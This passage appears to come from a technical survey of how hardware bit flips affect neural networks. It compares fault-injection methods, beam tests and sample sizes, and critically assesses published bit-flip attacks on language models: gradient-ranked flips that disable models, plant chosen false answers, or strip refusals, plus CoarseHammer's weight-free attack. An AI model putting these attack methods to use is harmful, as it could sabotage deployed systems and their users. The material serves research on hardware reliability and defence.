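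Only exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In the smallest model, flips at positions 10, 11, 26 and 27 raised the loss, and flips at positions 12 to 14 and 28 to 30 produced invalid numbers. The pattern repeats after 16 positions because each register holds two BF16 values. The inference study tested position 30 but not position 14, so wherever its models packed two 16-bit numbers into a register, it missed the top exponent bit of one of them.

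A training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient, the direction in which to change each weight. Faults in the forward pass rarely affected the final loss. Faults in the backward pass could raise the size of the gradient from about 2 to as much as 10^19, or to infinity. Training programs usually limit large gradients by clipping, which multiplies the gradient by *τ*/*G* when its size *G* exceeds a limit *τ*. When *G* is infinite, this factor is zero, so the model learns nothing from that batch of data.

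The harm depended heavily on how often faults occurred. Without faults, the smallest model reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps. With faults in every step, the loss was 7.38. It was 4.77 with faults in one step out of ten, 4.33 with one in a hundred and 4.30 with one in a thousand. At the lowest rate, a run had only about one faulty step, which had no measurable effect.

Altenbernd and colleagues warn that their injection rates exceed those reported for large training systems and call the experiments stress tests. They cite Google, where silent corruption disrupted Gemini training every one to two weeks, and Meta, which reported six incidents in 54 days. The longest runs in the experiments had a fault about once every 100 steps, in the two parts of the backward pass where faults did the most damage. After 10,000 steps, those runs were 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind. A real fleet wouldn't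 necessarily be delayed as much. But the experiments used a single GPU, so they couldn't show how one bad gradient spreads when thousands of GPUs combine their results, which could make a rare fault more damaging.

They also built a detector that looks for sudden jumps in the weight updates and repeats the suspect step. This brought the loss back to its fault-free value and slowed training by about 1 per cent. But they kept the injector off during the repeated step, whereas a defective chip might well fail again.

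### Simulating the circuit

Circuit simulators compute the state of a chip design at each clock cycle. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) simulates Gemmini, an openly available systolic array. A systolic array is a grid of small units that each multiply two numbers, add the product to a running total and pass their inputs to their neighbours. ENFOR-SA runs nearly all of a neural network in PyTorch and uses the simulated grid only for the piece of a matrix multiplication that contains the fault.

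For the first layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, simulating only an 8 × 8 grid took 5.9 seconds, compared with 1 hour 16 minutes for the full chip. Over five grid sizes, the average speed-up was 569-fold. Complete experiments took 6 per cent longer on average than software injection. Tonetto and colleagues gave the same faults to ENFOR-SA and HDFIT, another circuit-level injector, and the two produced identical faulty matrices. They compared ENFOR-SA with the full-chip simulation only on speed. ENFOR-SA leaves out the memories and controllers around the grid, so it can't show the effects of faults in them.

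The experiments covered nearly 42 million faults injected into ten image classifiers that use 8-bit integers. Flips injected in software changed the classification in 2.98 per cent of trials on average, compared with 0.55 per cent for flips in the simulated circuit. Much of the difference comes from masking inside the grid. In ResNet-50, only 37 to 72 per cent of flips in the registers that hold weights reached the layer's output, depending on the register's place in the grid.

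The gap between software and circuit injection was 1.6-fold for GoogLeNet but 11-fold for DeiT-T, a small vision transformer, so dividing every software result by five wouldn't correct it. The level of injection can also change which of two models seems safer. Software injection made DeiT-T look almost four times as fragile as MobileNetV2, while circuit injection made MobileNetV2 look slightly more fragile.

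Gemmini is much simpler than a commercial GPU, but the circuit designs of commercial GPUs are normally secret. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, written mostly by Nvidia researchers, used one of these designs, although it simulated only two of the GPU's many processor blocks. The researchers fixed single wires permanently at 0 or 1 while the simulated GPU ran 63 small arithmetic programs. About half of the corrupted values became zero, and only 1 per cent became infinite or invalid. Among the other errors, exponent bits flipped least often. Flips in those bits cause most of the damage in injection studies, so an injector that picks every bit equally often may exaggerate the harm from a defective arithmetic circuit. It may also miss the worst cases, because faults in the control logic often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of a processor block's output. The study suggests that software injectors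 should draw errors from these measured patterns.

Even for one kind of circuit, the answer depends on how the researcher describes it. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, tested four descriptions of a tensor core, the part of a GPU that multiplies small matrices. These are their results for 32-bit floating-point numbers:

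| Method | Faults that corrupted the output | Time per execution |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed logic simulation | 64% | 1.7 seconds |
| Emulation on reconfigurable chips | 5% | 0.9 seconds |
| Simplified structural simulation | 87% | 0.05 seconds |
| High-level graph model | 33% | under 50 microseconds |

The descriptions were meant to be equivalent, but the simulated circuit had nearly twice as many storage cells as the emulated one, and the two simpler models had shorter pipelines. The spread therefore reflects differences between the circuits as well as the methods, so a vulnerability percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which design was tested.

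### Real chips in a neutron beam

A neutron beam can cause faults anywhere in the exposed chip, including circuits that no injector can reach. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) used beams in Britain and the United States to test two Nvidia GPUs running image-recognition networks. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with about 13 per hour at sea level. They tested each network for at least 24 hours, not counting set-up and restarts, and kept the error rate below one per thousand runs so that two strikes would rarely affect the same run.

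Up to 61 per cent of the silent errors changed what the network detected or how it classified an image. ECC reduced the overall error rate about tenfold but did not prevent serious errors that began in unprotected parts of the GPU.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues then tried to reproduce the beam results with NVBitFI. For YOLOv3, a network that locates objects in images, the beam's misdetection rate was 8.66 times the rate from single bit flips. The injected rate came very close to the beam's only with more complex faults, such as replacing a value in all 32 threads of a warp, a group that a GPU runs together. They injected faults only into images that had already produced serious errors in the beam, which probably raised the injected rates. The complex faults may therefore match the beam less closely than these rates suggest, and single flips may fall even further short.

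This is compatible with the LLTFI and ENFOR-SA results, even though simple injection exaggerated the danger in those. Simple injectors make *r* too high by ignoring faults that die out, and they can make *h* too low by corrupting one value where a real fault corrupts dozens. Which error is larger depends on the circuit and the network, so nobody can tell in advance whether a single-flip figure is too high or too low.

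Beam results also have large uncertainties. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) reports more than fifteen hours of effective beam time on seven types of GPU instruction, but the error bars were still wide because the researchers had only one GPU in the beam. They published only relative failure rates.

Ahmadilivani and colleagues calculate that testing each of the 50,000 images in a standard test set for one hour in a neutron beam would take 5.7 years. They tested batches of 32 images on two vision transformers and found 7.79 times as many misclassifications for images the model classified with low confidence as for random ones. But multiplying their reported error rates by the average neutron dose gives only about two errors per random batch for one of the transformers, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Their software injections support the general pattern,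 with faults changing the classification in 51 per cent of trials for the images classified with the lowest confidence and 1.5 per cent for those with the highest.

None of these beam tests involved a language model. They also targeted the GPU chip and avoided its main memory, which stores the weights and is where Rowhammer flips bits.

### Matching the level to the claim

Software injection is enough to test the claim that flipping certain stored weights disables a model. The claim is about what happens after the weights have changed, so the masking that made TensorFI's results misleading doesn't affect this test.

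Testing a claim about crashes requires at least compiler-level or instruction-level injection, because a tool that changes only weights and activations does not alter memory addresses. Single-bit flips in finished outputs are weak evidence at best about faults in arithmetic circuits. An instruction-level study is more convincing if it also injects errors across many threads, as in the beam comparison. Deciding which part of an accelerator to protect requires a simulation of that accelerator.

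Injectors start with a fault that has already happened, so they can estimate its consequences but not its frequency. To estimate how often a model will fail in service, researchers need beam tests or failure records from machines in use. Neither simulators nor beam tests can show that an attacker could cause the fault, whether by Rowhammer or with an electromagnetic pulse.

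## Shared model suites, sample sizes and outcome measures

Two teams can use the same injector on the same network architecture and still report different results. They may have trained the network differently, run it in different software, tested too few faults, or counted different things as damage. A shared suite of trained models removes the differences in training, but each team must still choose a sample size and decide how to measure damage.

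*Benchmark Suite for Resilience Assessment of Deep Learning Models* (Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared suite built at universities in Milan, Lyon and Turin. It contains 16 image-recognition models from 11 convolutional architectures, including ResNet, VGG and MobileNetV2. Each model comes with its trained weights, its training recipe, a list of the injected faults and the results. All the models use 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32), and none is a language model. The researchers published the suite on GitHub. The catalogue entry *ReADLBench* (Bosio, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) lists version 1, from July 2025, and describes the repository as public, although the catalogue's own link requires a login.

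### Five trainings of one network

To show why a suite is needed, Bolchini and colleagues trained ResNet20, a small network with about 270,000 weights, in five ways on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. All five versions reached about 91 per cent accuracy. The researchers then injected the same faults into the same weights of each version.

Two of the versions differed by 0.28 percentage points in their share of wrong predictions, or 465,556 out of 166 million predictions. Each of the roughly 16,600 faults was tested on all 10,000 images, so a single fault that reduces the network to guessing produces about 9,000 wrong predictions, and about fifty such faults would explain the whole difference. The effect on masking was larger. Training with Adam, a common method of adjusting the weights, led to at least 12 per cent more masked faults.

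A paper that gives only a network's name and accuracy doesn't identify the network precisely enough for anyone to repeat the paper's fault experiments. Papers on open-weight language models mostly avoid this problem if they name the exact version.

### The same weights in PyTorch and TensorFlow

Bolchini and colleagues also converted every model from PyTorch to TensorFlow, keeping the weights, and injected the same faults into both versions. Without faults, the two versions were almost equally accurate. *A Benchmark Suite to Evaluate DNN's Resilience*, a shorter paper on the suite by Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues, reports that ResNet20 masked 41.65 per cent of the faults in PyTorch and 46.65 per cent in TensorFlow. The share of wrong predictions differed by about 0.01 points.

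The definition of masking explains most of this. The suite counts a fault as masked only if all ten class scores stay exactly the same. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of an FP32 weight changes the weight by about one part in ten million, and whether that change affects the scores depends on how the software orders and rounds its sums. The flip almost never changes which class scores highest. A team would therefore conclude that the choice of software matters a good deal if it reported masking, but hardly at all if it reported wrong predictions.

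Neither TensorFlow nor PyTorch is consistently better at masking faults. The TensorFlow versions of the ResNet models had masking rates 4 to 7 percentage points higher than the PyTorch versions, but for MobileNetV2, the PyTorch rate was more than 15 points higher. Most of the TensorFlow tests ran on a different type of graphics card, so the software may not explain all of the difference.

Whether TensorFlow or PyTorch ranks higher on DeepLabV3, a model that assigns every pixel of a picture to a class, depends on the outcome measure. TensorFlow masked more faults (88.69 per cent, against 79.9 in PyTorch) but had more critical errors (2.31 per cent, against 1.35). Bolchini and colleagues attribute this to the two frameworks' different convolution algorithms, which the user can't force to be the same.

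The papers describe the faults as "stuck-at" faults, meaning that a bit is permanently 0 or permanently 1, but the injector probably flips each chosen bit and leaves it flipped. A stuck-at fault does nothing if the bit already has that value, so if the researchers had drawn both kinds equally often, about half of the faults would have been masked automatically. Both ResNet20 figures are below 50 per cent. The documentation for cad-polito-it's *Fault Injection Tool for the Reliability Assessment of Deep Learning Algorithms* also supports this reading, because it lists each fault by layer, weight and flipped bit, with no column for the direction. A team that injected literal stuck-at faults into the same weights would get about 71 per cent masked in PyTorch instead of 42, and half as many wrong predictions.

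### How many faults to inject

Nobody can test every possible fault in a large model, so most teams test a random sample. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, explain when the usual formula for the sample size is valid:

*n* = *N* / (1 + *e*² (*N* − 1) / (*t*² *p*(1 − *p*)))

- *n* is the number of faults to inject.
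- *N* is the number of possible faults.
- *e* is the margin of error as a fraction, so 0.01 means one percentage point.
- *t* depends on the confidence level. It is 1.96 for 95 per cent and about 2.58 for 99 per cent.
- *p* is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. If nobody knows it, 0.5 is the safe choice because it gives the largest sample.

If each fault is a single bit flip, *N* is 128 billion for a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights. For 99 per cent confidence and a one-point margin, *t*² *p*(1 − *p*) is 1.664 and *e*² (*N* − 1) is about 12.8 million. Dividing 12.8 million by 1.664 gives about 7.7 million, and dividing 128 billion by that gives about 16,600 injections. A three-point margin needs about 1,850.

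The size of the model hardly affects the number of injections needed. For ResNet-20, with 17 million possible faults, the formula gives 16,625 injections, 16 fewer than for the language model. The margin of error matters far more, since halving it requires four times as many injections.

A one-point margin of error may still be too coarse. If only 0.5 per cent of flips cause a failure, the actual margin with 16,600 injections is about 0.14 points, more than a quarter of the failure rate.

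The formula also covers only the choice of faults, not the choice of test inputs. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, injected about 9,600 faults into most layers of two networks, enough for a margin of error of one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. To save time, they tested each fault on only 37 handwritten digits in one network and seven photographs in the other. One photograph, of several horses, was much more sensitive than the rest, with about 10 per cent more serious errors when the fault was in the first layer. Seven photographs are too few to show how common such pictures are. The same problem arises with prompts for a language model, and injecting more faults doesn't solve it.

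### What a random sample misses

A random sample of faults gives a fair average for the whole network but can be very imprecise for a single layer. Only 27 of the 16,625 faults in the ResNet-20 sample fall in the first layer, so the worst-case margin of error there is about 25 percentage points.

Ruospo, Gavarini and their co-authors point out that the formula assumes every fault is equally likely to cause a failure, which is untrue when some layers and bit positions are more fragile than others. They therefore recommend drawing a separate sample for each group of similar faults, such as all flips of one bit position in one layer. To check this advice, they tested every possible fault in two networks, which took 37 days for ResNet-20 and 54 days for MobileNetV2, which has 141 million possible faults. The table gives the margin of error averaged over the layers, in percentage points.

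| Sampling plan | ResNet-20: faults | ResNet-20: margin | MobileNetV2: faults | MobileNetV2: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample for the network | 16,625 | 1.57 | 16,639 | 3.28 |
| One sample per layer | 307,650 | 0.19 | 838,988 | 0.01 |
| One per bit position in each layer | 4,885,760 | 0.06 | 14,894,400 | 0.001 |
| The same, with *p* estimated from the weights | 207,837 | 0.08 | 778,951 | 0.008 |

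The plan in the last row needs about 95 per cent fewer injections than the one in the row above. It estimates *p* for each bit position from how much a flip there would change the weights on average, and runs few tests on positions where the change is tiny. This assumes that bigger changes do more harm. The full tests support this assumption for these two FP32 image networks, but it would need to be rechecked for another format or architecture, and a sample drawn this way is badly suited to finding exceptions.

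Random sampling is weakest against claims about targeted flips. Suppose that 25 of the 128 billion bits in the language model are critical. The chance that 16,600 random draws hit at least one of them is about

16,600 × 25 / 128,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000003,

or 3 in a million. A 95 per cent chance of hitting one would take about 14 billion injections, which is more than 450 years of work at one injection per second. Even if none of the 16,600 flips did any harm, the model could still have up to 23 million critical bits at 95 per cent confidence. A random campaign therefore can't refute a claim that a few chosen flips disable a model.

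Random campaigns can still find catastrophic flips. In a BF16 model, one bit in 16 is a top exponent bit, so 16,600 draws would hit about a thousand of them. But random campaigns can miss rarer effects, such as a flip that removes a model's refusals but leaves its text fluent. Attacks that need several flips at once are even harder to find this way, because each flip may be harmless alone. Testing a claim about either kind of effect means flipping the specific bits the claim names.

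### Testing every bit

If a model is small enough, researchers can test every bit instead of a sample. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei tested a handwritten-digit recognition network running on an AMD-Xilinx accelerator. The compiled model file, which holds instructions and settings as well as weights, is 5.8 kilobytes. They flipped each of its roughly 47,000 bits in turn, loaded the altered file onto the real accelerator and ran 10,000 test images.

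| Result of the flip | Share of bits |
|---|---|
| Accuracy unchanged | 63.9% |
| Accuracy slightly lower | 14.9% |
| Accuracy much lower | 4.5% |
| Program failed | 8.7% |
| Whole system froze | 8.1% |

The system froze so often that Gongye and Fei used a second computer to watch the device and reset it automatically. In total, about a fifth of the bits caused a serious failure. (The paper's abstract gives about a quarter, which doesn't match its own results.)

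Only about 15 of these bits were in the 568 bytes that hold the weights and biases, or 0.33 per cent of the bits there. In the instructions for the three layers, 22 to 35 per cent of the bits caused a serious failure when flipped. Testing with an injector that changes only weights would have made this network look almost immune to single flips. When Gongye and Fei saved the same network in TorchScript, a PyTorch format for finished models, 40 per cent of flips made the program fail but hardly any lowered the network's accuracy.

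These percentages don't apply to large language models. Gongye and Fei found a similar share in a 10.1-kilobyte model. But in a 16-gigabyte language model, nearly every bit belongs to a weight, so instructions and settings make up only a tiny part.

Their finding about scaling factors is more likely to apply to larger models. Quantized networks use these factors to bring the results of integer arithmetic back into range, and a single factor can affect a whole layer. In one example, flipping the top bit changed a factor from 134 to 6, which pushed most of the layer's values to the two ends of the range and reduced the network's accuracy to chance. They repeated the test on ResNet-18, an image classifier with a thousand classes, flipping the top bit of each layer's factor. More than half of these flips reduced its accuracy to chance. Such bits are very rare, so a random sample would probably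 miss them, but a researcher who knows how quantization works can test them directly.

An exhaustive test has no sampling error, but its results apply only to the kinds of fault it includes. Gongye and Fei tested none of the more than one billion possible pairs of the 47,000 bits. For the 8-billion-weight model, testing even the single flips would take about 4,000 years at one per second.

### What counts as damage

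Researchers also classify the same result differently. The suite from Milan, Lyon and Turin calls a fault non-critical if the scores change but the predicted class stays the same, and SDC-1 if the predicted class is wrong. Ruospo, Pappalardo and their co-authors, all of whom also worked on the suite, use a different scale in their 2025 article. It depends on the network's confidence, that is, the score of its top class. Suppose that a fault-free network identifies a picture with 90 per cent confidence:

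| Effect of the fault | Name in the suite | Name in the 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| No change in any score | Masked | Masked |
| Same class, confidence 88% | Non-critical | Safe |
| Same class, confidence 80% | Non-critical | Unsafe |
| Different class | SDC-1 | Unsafe |

The share of "unsafe" faults will therefore usually be higher than the share of SDC-1 faults, even if both teams have identical data.

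The definitions differ for other tasks. In the suite, a DeepLabV3 error counts as tolerable if it changes less than 1 per cent of the pixels and no class appears or disappears, and as critical otherwise. For DeepLabV3, "masked" means the pixel labels are unchanged, even if the scores behind them have changed, so its masking rate isn't comparable with ResNet20's. In their beam tests, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues called an error critical if it affected which objects the network detected, and tolerable otherwise.

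It also matters whether a percentage counts faults or runs, because one fault can affect different inputs differently. In an example from the documentation of the suite's injector, a flip tested on 10,000 images was masked for 701, changed only the scores for 9,298 and changed the prediction for one. This flip would be rated almost harmless if runs were counted, but critical if the count included every fault that ever causes a wrong prediction.

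### When accuracy hides the failure

Language models are harder to score than image classifiers because they can fail in many more ways. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that a drop in accuracy doesn't fully describe the effect of a bit flip. They tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, along with nine vision-language models, each of which answers questions about pictures and uses one of those three models to produce the text. For each language model, they took 64 candidate bits from each of five published methods for finding damaging bits. They flipped one bit at a time in software and made no claim about whether hardware could produce the faults.

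They used three measures:

- *Relative accuracy drop* is 1 − *a*/*A*, where *A* is the accuracy without the flip and *a* is the accuracy with it. For the language models, they measured accuracy on 1,140 questions from MMLU, a test with four possible answers per question.
- *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.
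- *Output string dominance* is the share of questions that get the model's most common answer. If it is above 0.5, the model gives the same answer to more than half of the questions.

The outcome measures often gave conflicting results. The AttentionBreaker method found 64 bits in Llama-2, of which 61 raised perplexity from 8.4 to more than 1,000, a sign of complete collapse. Yet only one of the 64 cut accuracy by half or more. In Mistral, 62 of the 64 bits found by the same method cut accuracy by that much.

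Llama-2 was not necessarily more robust. Without a flip, it answers 47.1 per cent of the questions correctly, while Mistral answers 64.1 per cent. Guessing among four answers gives about 25 per cent, so falling to that level is a relative drop of 0.47 for Llama-2 and 0.61 for Mistral. Only Mistral's drop would exceed a threshold of 0.5.

The scoring also seems to have given the broken model credit for answers it would never have produced. After 60 of the 64 flips, at least 90 per cent of Llama-2's preferred first tokens were something other than A, B, C or D, often a line break. If the scoring had counted these tokens as wrong answers, accuracy would have been below 10 per cent, but it was above 23 per cent after nearly all of the flips. The scoring must therefore have compared only the probabilities of the four letters. Multiple-choice tests are commonly scored this way, which is reasonable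 for a working model but can hide the fact that a damaged one no longer answers at all.

Perplexity can also miss damaging flips. Progressive bit search, another of the five methods, found 64 bits in Mistral. Of these, 44 cut accuracy by at least half when flipped, but only 37 raised perplexity to 100 or more, so at least seven damaging flips left perplexity below 100. A fixed threshold is also unsuitable for comparing models, because two of the three vision-language models based on Gemma had a perplexity above 100 before any bit flips. The ratio to the fault-free value would be more informative.

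Checking whether one answer dominates can reveal damage that accuracy misses. At least 14 of the bit flips that progressive bit search found in Llama-2 lowered accuracy by less than a tenth but made the model give one answer, usually A, to more than half of the questions. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the undamaged model gave its most common answer, so some of these flips may only have pushed an existing bias just over the threshold. In Mistral, at least 31 flips found by the same method cut accuracy by half or more without making any single answer dominant.

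Wang and colleagues then flipped the same positions in the vision-language models without searching again. All 64 AttentionBreaker bits from Llama-2 cut accuracy by at least half in each of the three models built on it, whereas only one did so in Llama-2 itself. Most of the increase may come from the test rather than greater fragility, because the picture questions had open answers and a broken model could not score 25 per cent by guessing. Results varied widely between methods and models. In the models built on Gemma, no bit from four of the five methods cut accuracy by half, while five or six bits from the fifth did.

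These counts cover only bits that a search had already picked out as dangerous, so "62 of 64" doesn't estimate how many of Mistral's bits are critical. A low count doesn't refute the original attacks either, because Wang and colleagues flipped each bit alone, while most of the methods were designed to choose bits that do their damage together.

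## Checking claims that a few chosen bit flips disable a model

Random sampling and exhaustive testing are both impractical for finding a handful of critical bits in a large model, so attack researchers calculate which flips should do the most damage. In published work, they differ greatly in how far they also tested whether real memory would produce those flips.

### How a search chooses its bits

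Nearly all of these attacks rank bits with the gradient familiar from training, which gives for each weight how quickly the loss on some sample inputs changes as that weight changes. One pass forwards and one backwards through the model gives the gradient for every weight at once. If flipping a bit would change a weight *w* by Δ*w*, the loss *L* changes by roughly

Δ*L* ≈ (∂*L*/∂*w*) × Δ*w*.

A flip therefore ranks high if the loss is sensitive to the weight and the flip changes the weight a lot. The formula is accurate only for small changes, and many flips cause large ones, so the search tests the highest-ranked flips one at a time. It keeps the most damaging one and, if the model still works, repeats the process on the altered model.

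Whether a bit flip raises or lowers a weight depends on the bit already stored there, and the gradient for one weight depends on the values of many others. With an open-weight model, an attacker can do the whole search for which bits to flip on a private copy.

Adnan Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan published this method in 2019 as progressive bit search, and most later attacks build on it. A different group, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, applied it to six small image and speech networks in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), assuming that every chosen flip succeeds. Four of the networks fell to chance accuracy within 6 to 19 flips, and the other two ended just above chance. These results support the 2019 claim that a few chosen flips can disable a model, but they don't test whether an attacker can make those flips in real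 hardware. DeepHammer, a Rowhammer version of the attack, addressed that question in 2020.

### One flip in a language model

Fan's group at Arizona State University later adapted the search to language models. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight can wreck a BF16 model, so a one-flip attack is not surprising in that format. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) made the task harder in *SBFA* by requiring the changed weight to stay between the smallest and largest weights of its layer. In their FP16 example, a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, so the search rejects the flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768. The largest change it allows to that weight is a sign flip, which gives −0.5.

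They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. In BF16, the best single flip cut accuracy to zero in every model, both on MMLU and on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. When the search was limited to INT8 weights, one flip pushed accuracy below chance in 11 of 14 cases, and the other three needed three to seven flips. Quantized models also keep some parameters in a 16-bit format, and when the search included those, one flip was enough in every case.

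Guo and colleagues report the best of three runs, and they used the same 100 test questions to pick the flip and to measure the damage. Both choices usually make an attack look more effective, but luck can't explain a fall from about 70 correct answers to none. A score of zero is also well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing on MMLU. They count an answer only if it exactly matches the reference, so the broken models had presumably stopped giving valid answers. Flips found with MMLU also cut scores on other tests, though two models still got 32 and 41 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions.

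The search took about 18 minutes on one A100 for the 14-billion-weight model. It scored only 15,569 of the model's 14.8 billion weights because it skipped those whose gradients were too small to matter. In each BF16 case, between 7 and 62 of the 100 flips it tried were enough to disable the model. When the researchers excluded the part of Llama-3.1-8B with the most critical bits, they still found 18 elsewhere, so protecting one part of a model may not help much.

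If a search finds no damaging bit flips, the model may be robust, or the search may be poor. In an earlier attack, one team flipped 500 sign bits in a 1.8-billion-weight Qwen model, and its accuracy on SST-2 was still 94 per cent. SBFA reduced the same model's accuracy to zero with one flip.

All of this took place in software. Guo and colleagues plot the critical bits by layer and component, but a hardware team would also need to know the direction of each flip.

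### A chosen wrong answer

In *TFL*, the same three researchers (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) then tried to make a model give a particular false answer while otherwise working normally. They asked about the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world, and searched for flips that would produce answers such as John Adams and Mount Chimborazo, with a penalty for damage to unrelated tasks. They needed 3 or 4 flips in Qwen3-8B, 7 in a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model and 13 or 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the number format.

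These answers were easy targets because the models already ranked them as fairly likely. Targeting the made-up names "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" in Qwen3-8B took 32 flips and harmed the model's other abilities more.

The claim that the attack barely affects unrelated answers is less well supported. The main table gives no scores for the unaltered models, so the best comparison is with PrisonBreak, an attack that removes refusals. The three models scored 61 to 73 per cent on trivia questions after 50 PrisonBreak flips, but only 36 to 52 per cent after TFL's few flips. If the scoring was the same, TFL considerably damaged the models' factual knowledge, although its scores on reading and mathematics were mostly higher than PrisonBreak's. The scores listed for Qwen3-8B in INT8 also appear in two other tables as BF16 results, so a team repeating the experiment wouldn't know which format to compare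 with.

Guo and colleagues ran the search on two A100 GPUs but did the Rowhammer work on a desktop with an Intel i7-3770 processor and two 4-gigabyte DDR3 modules. They found 5.49 million cells that Rowhammer could flip, split almost equally between flips from 0 to 1 and flips from 1 to 0. That is about 80 in every million bits if they profiled both modules completely. They also tested one DDR4 module.

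The count shows that this old memory flips easily, but it isn't enough to show that the chosen weights changed and that a model then named the wrong president. The desktop could hardly have run these models, since even the smallest, in INT8, would fill almost all of its 8 gigabytes of memory. The main attack changes only the last layer, so a hardware test could load that layer alone. But models of this size usually run from GPU memory, and DDR3 results are very weak evidence about it. GPUHammer, a separate attack, targets GPU memory.

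### A single flip over the network

In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) claim to have carried out a complete attack. They studied Qwen and DeepSeek models in GGUF, a file format often used to run quantized models on ordinary computers. For the hardware test, they logged in remotely to a machine running a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights. They report that they could flip one chosen bit in as little as 31.7 seconds, and that the flip cut accuracy from 73.5 per cent to zero.

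The hardware figures are hard to believe as they stand. Yan and colleagues define attack frequency as memory accesses per unit of time and report 464.3 per second for one run. With a refresh every 64 milliseconds, that is about 30 accesses between refreshes. The weakest chip Kim and colleagues tested needed 4,800 activations of each neighbouring row to flip a bit, about 160 times as many. Each recorded "access" might be a burst of many accesses, but Yan and colleagues don't define it that way.

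The same run supposedly produced 35,460 flips, although it targeted a single bit. A weak cell normally flips in one direction and stays there until something rewrites it. Dividing 35,460 by 464.3 per second gives about 76 seconds, which fits the time allowed for a run, so Yan and colleagues seem to have counted the same events both as accesses and as flips. They do not name the processor or memory module, and they offer their code only by email after a review, so readers cannot check the hardware claim from the paper alone.

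The evidence about the model is also unclear. The paper compares 15 selected bits with 15 random ones, but describes each group as undergoing "500-bit flip units", so it is uncertain how many bits changed at once. Flipping the bits chosen to make the model harmful lowered its average accuracy to 5.2 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for random bits, and supposedly made it produce harmful content in 91.2 per cent of samples. It would be odd for a model with such low accuracy to produce harmful content so reliably.

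According to the abstract, one flip made a model reply to ordinary queries by saying that humans should be exterminated. But the example in the appendix begins with a request to explain why humanity ought to be exterminated. The undamaged model avoided the question and the altered one answered it. At most, the example shows that the flip weakened the model's refusal, and one pair of answers can't rule out ordinary variation between runs.

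### Damage without the weights

Abumandour and colleagues found a way to do crude damage to a model without knowing its weights, so keeping the weights secret does not fully protect it. Quantization shrinks most weights to 8 bits or fewer, but software keeps some small parts of the model in a wider format because they take up little space and rounding them would hurt accuracy. In image networks these parts are the biases, which are numbers added to a layer's outputs. In language models they are mainly the normalization weights, which rescale the activations. Flipping a bit in one of these wider numbers can change it enormously, and each number affects a whole channel of the network.

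Their attack, CoarseHammer, needs only the model's architecture, which reveals where these parts are. It accepts a flip at any of their bits, so it has no use for gradients. A uniformly random experiment would hardly ever notice this weakness, since ordinary quantized weights hold more than 99.96 per cent of a language model's parameter bits. With up to 64 random flips anywhere in the model, at most 12.5 per cent of runs reached chance accuracy. The results for CoarseHammer come from three kinds of test:

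| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software, assuming every flip succeeds | Six small networks and four language models | Chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs on every model |
| Simulated memory with very few weak cells | The six small networks | Success in up to 84% of runs; three older attacks never succeeded |
| Real desktop with built-in Rowhammer protection | Five of the small networks and the four language models | Median accuracy of 25% for all four language models |

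The language models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. In the software test, the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. On the desktop, about 65 flips landed each time a language model was loaded, so that attack was less economical but still worked. Among the image networks, ResNet50 fell from 96.1 to 21.6 per cent. (The broken language models scored 25 per cent on MMLU, while those in the SBFA tests scored zero. The likely reason is a scoring program that compares only the four answer letters, as Wang and colleagues' seems to have done.)

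The simulation exaggerates the advantage over older attacks if one takes its memory as typical. Suppose that an attacker has examined *m* pages of memory and each cell is weak with probability *p*. The chance that at least one page has a weak cell at exactly the required position is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

One gibibyte contains 262,144 pages of 4 kibibytes. At the simulation's lowest rate, 0.01 weak cells per million, *P* is only 0.26 per cent. But Abumandour and colleagues also cite a test of 40 DDR4 modules in which the median was 33 per million, and at that rate *P* is above 99.9 per cent. On such a module, finding a suitable weak cell for a single chosen bit is not the main obstacle. The attacker still has to get the model's data into the page that contains it. The average page would also have about one weak cell, so the intended flip could easily come with an unintended one. A few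 stray flips hardly matter to an attacker who only wants to break the model, but they could ruin an attack like TFL, which depends on leaving everything else intact.

Abumandour and colleagues attacked only public models, but they withheld the weights from the attack program, which is a fair test of whether it needs them. Their results imply that keeping the weights secret does not protect a quantized model from being disabled, though it still blocks the searches behind SBFA and TFL. An attacker would have to learn the model's architecture and run code on the machine that holds the model, and that machine's memory would have to be vulnerable. Results from a desktop running small models are little evidence about a large commercial model spread over many GPUs.

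The software part of this claim is unusually easy for outsiders to replicate. It concerns the share of random runs that fail, so another team can draw its own flips without needing a secret list of bits. With 200 runs per language model, as in the original experiment, a success rate of 81.5 per cent has a margin of error of about five points.

### Replaying a released altered model

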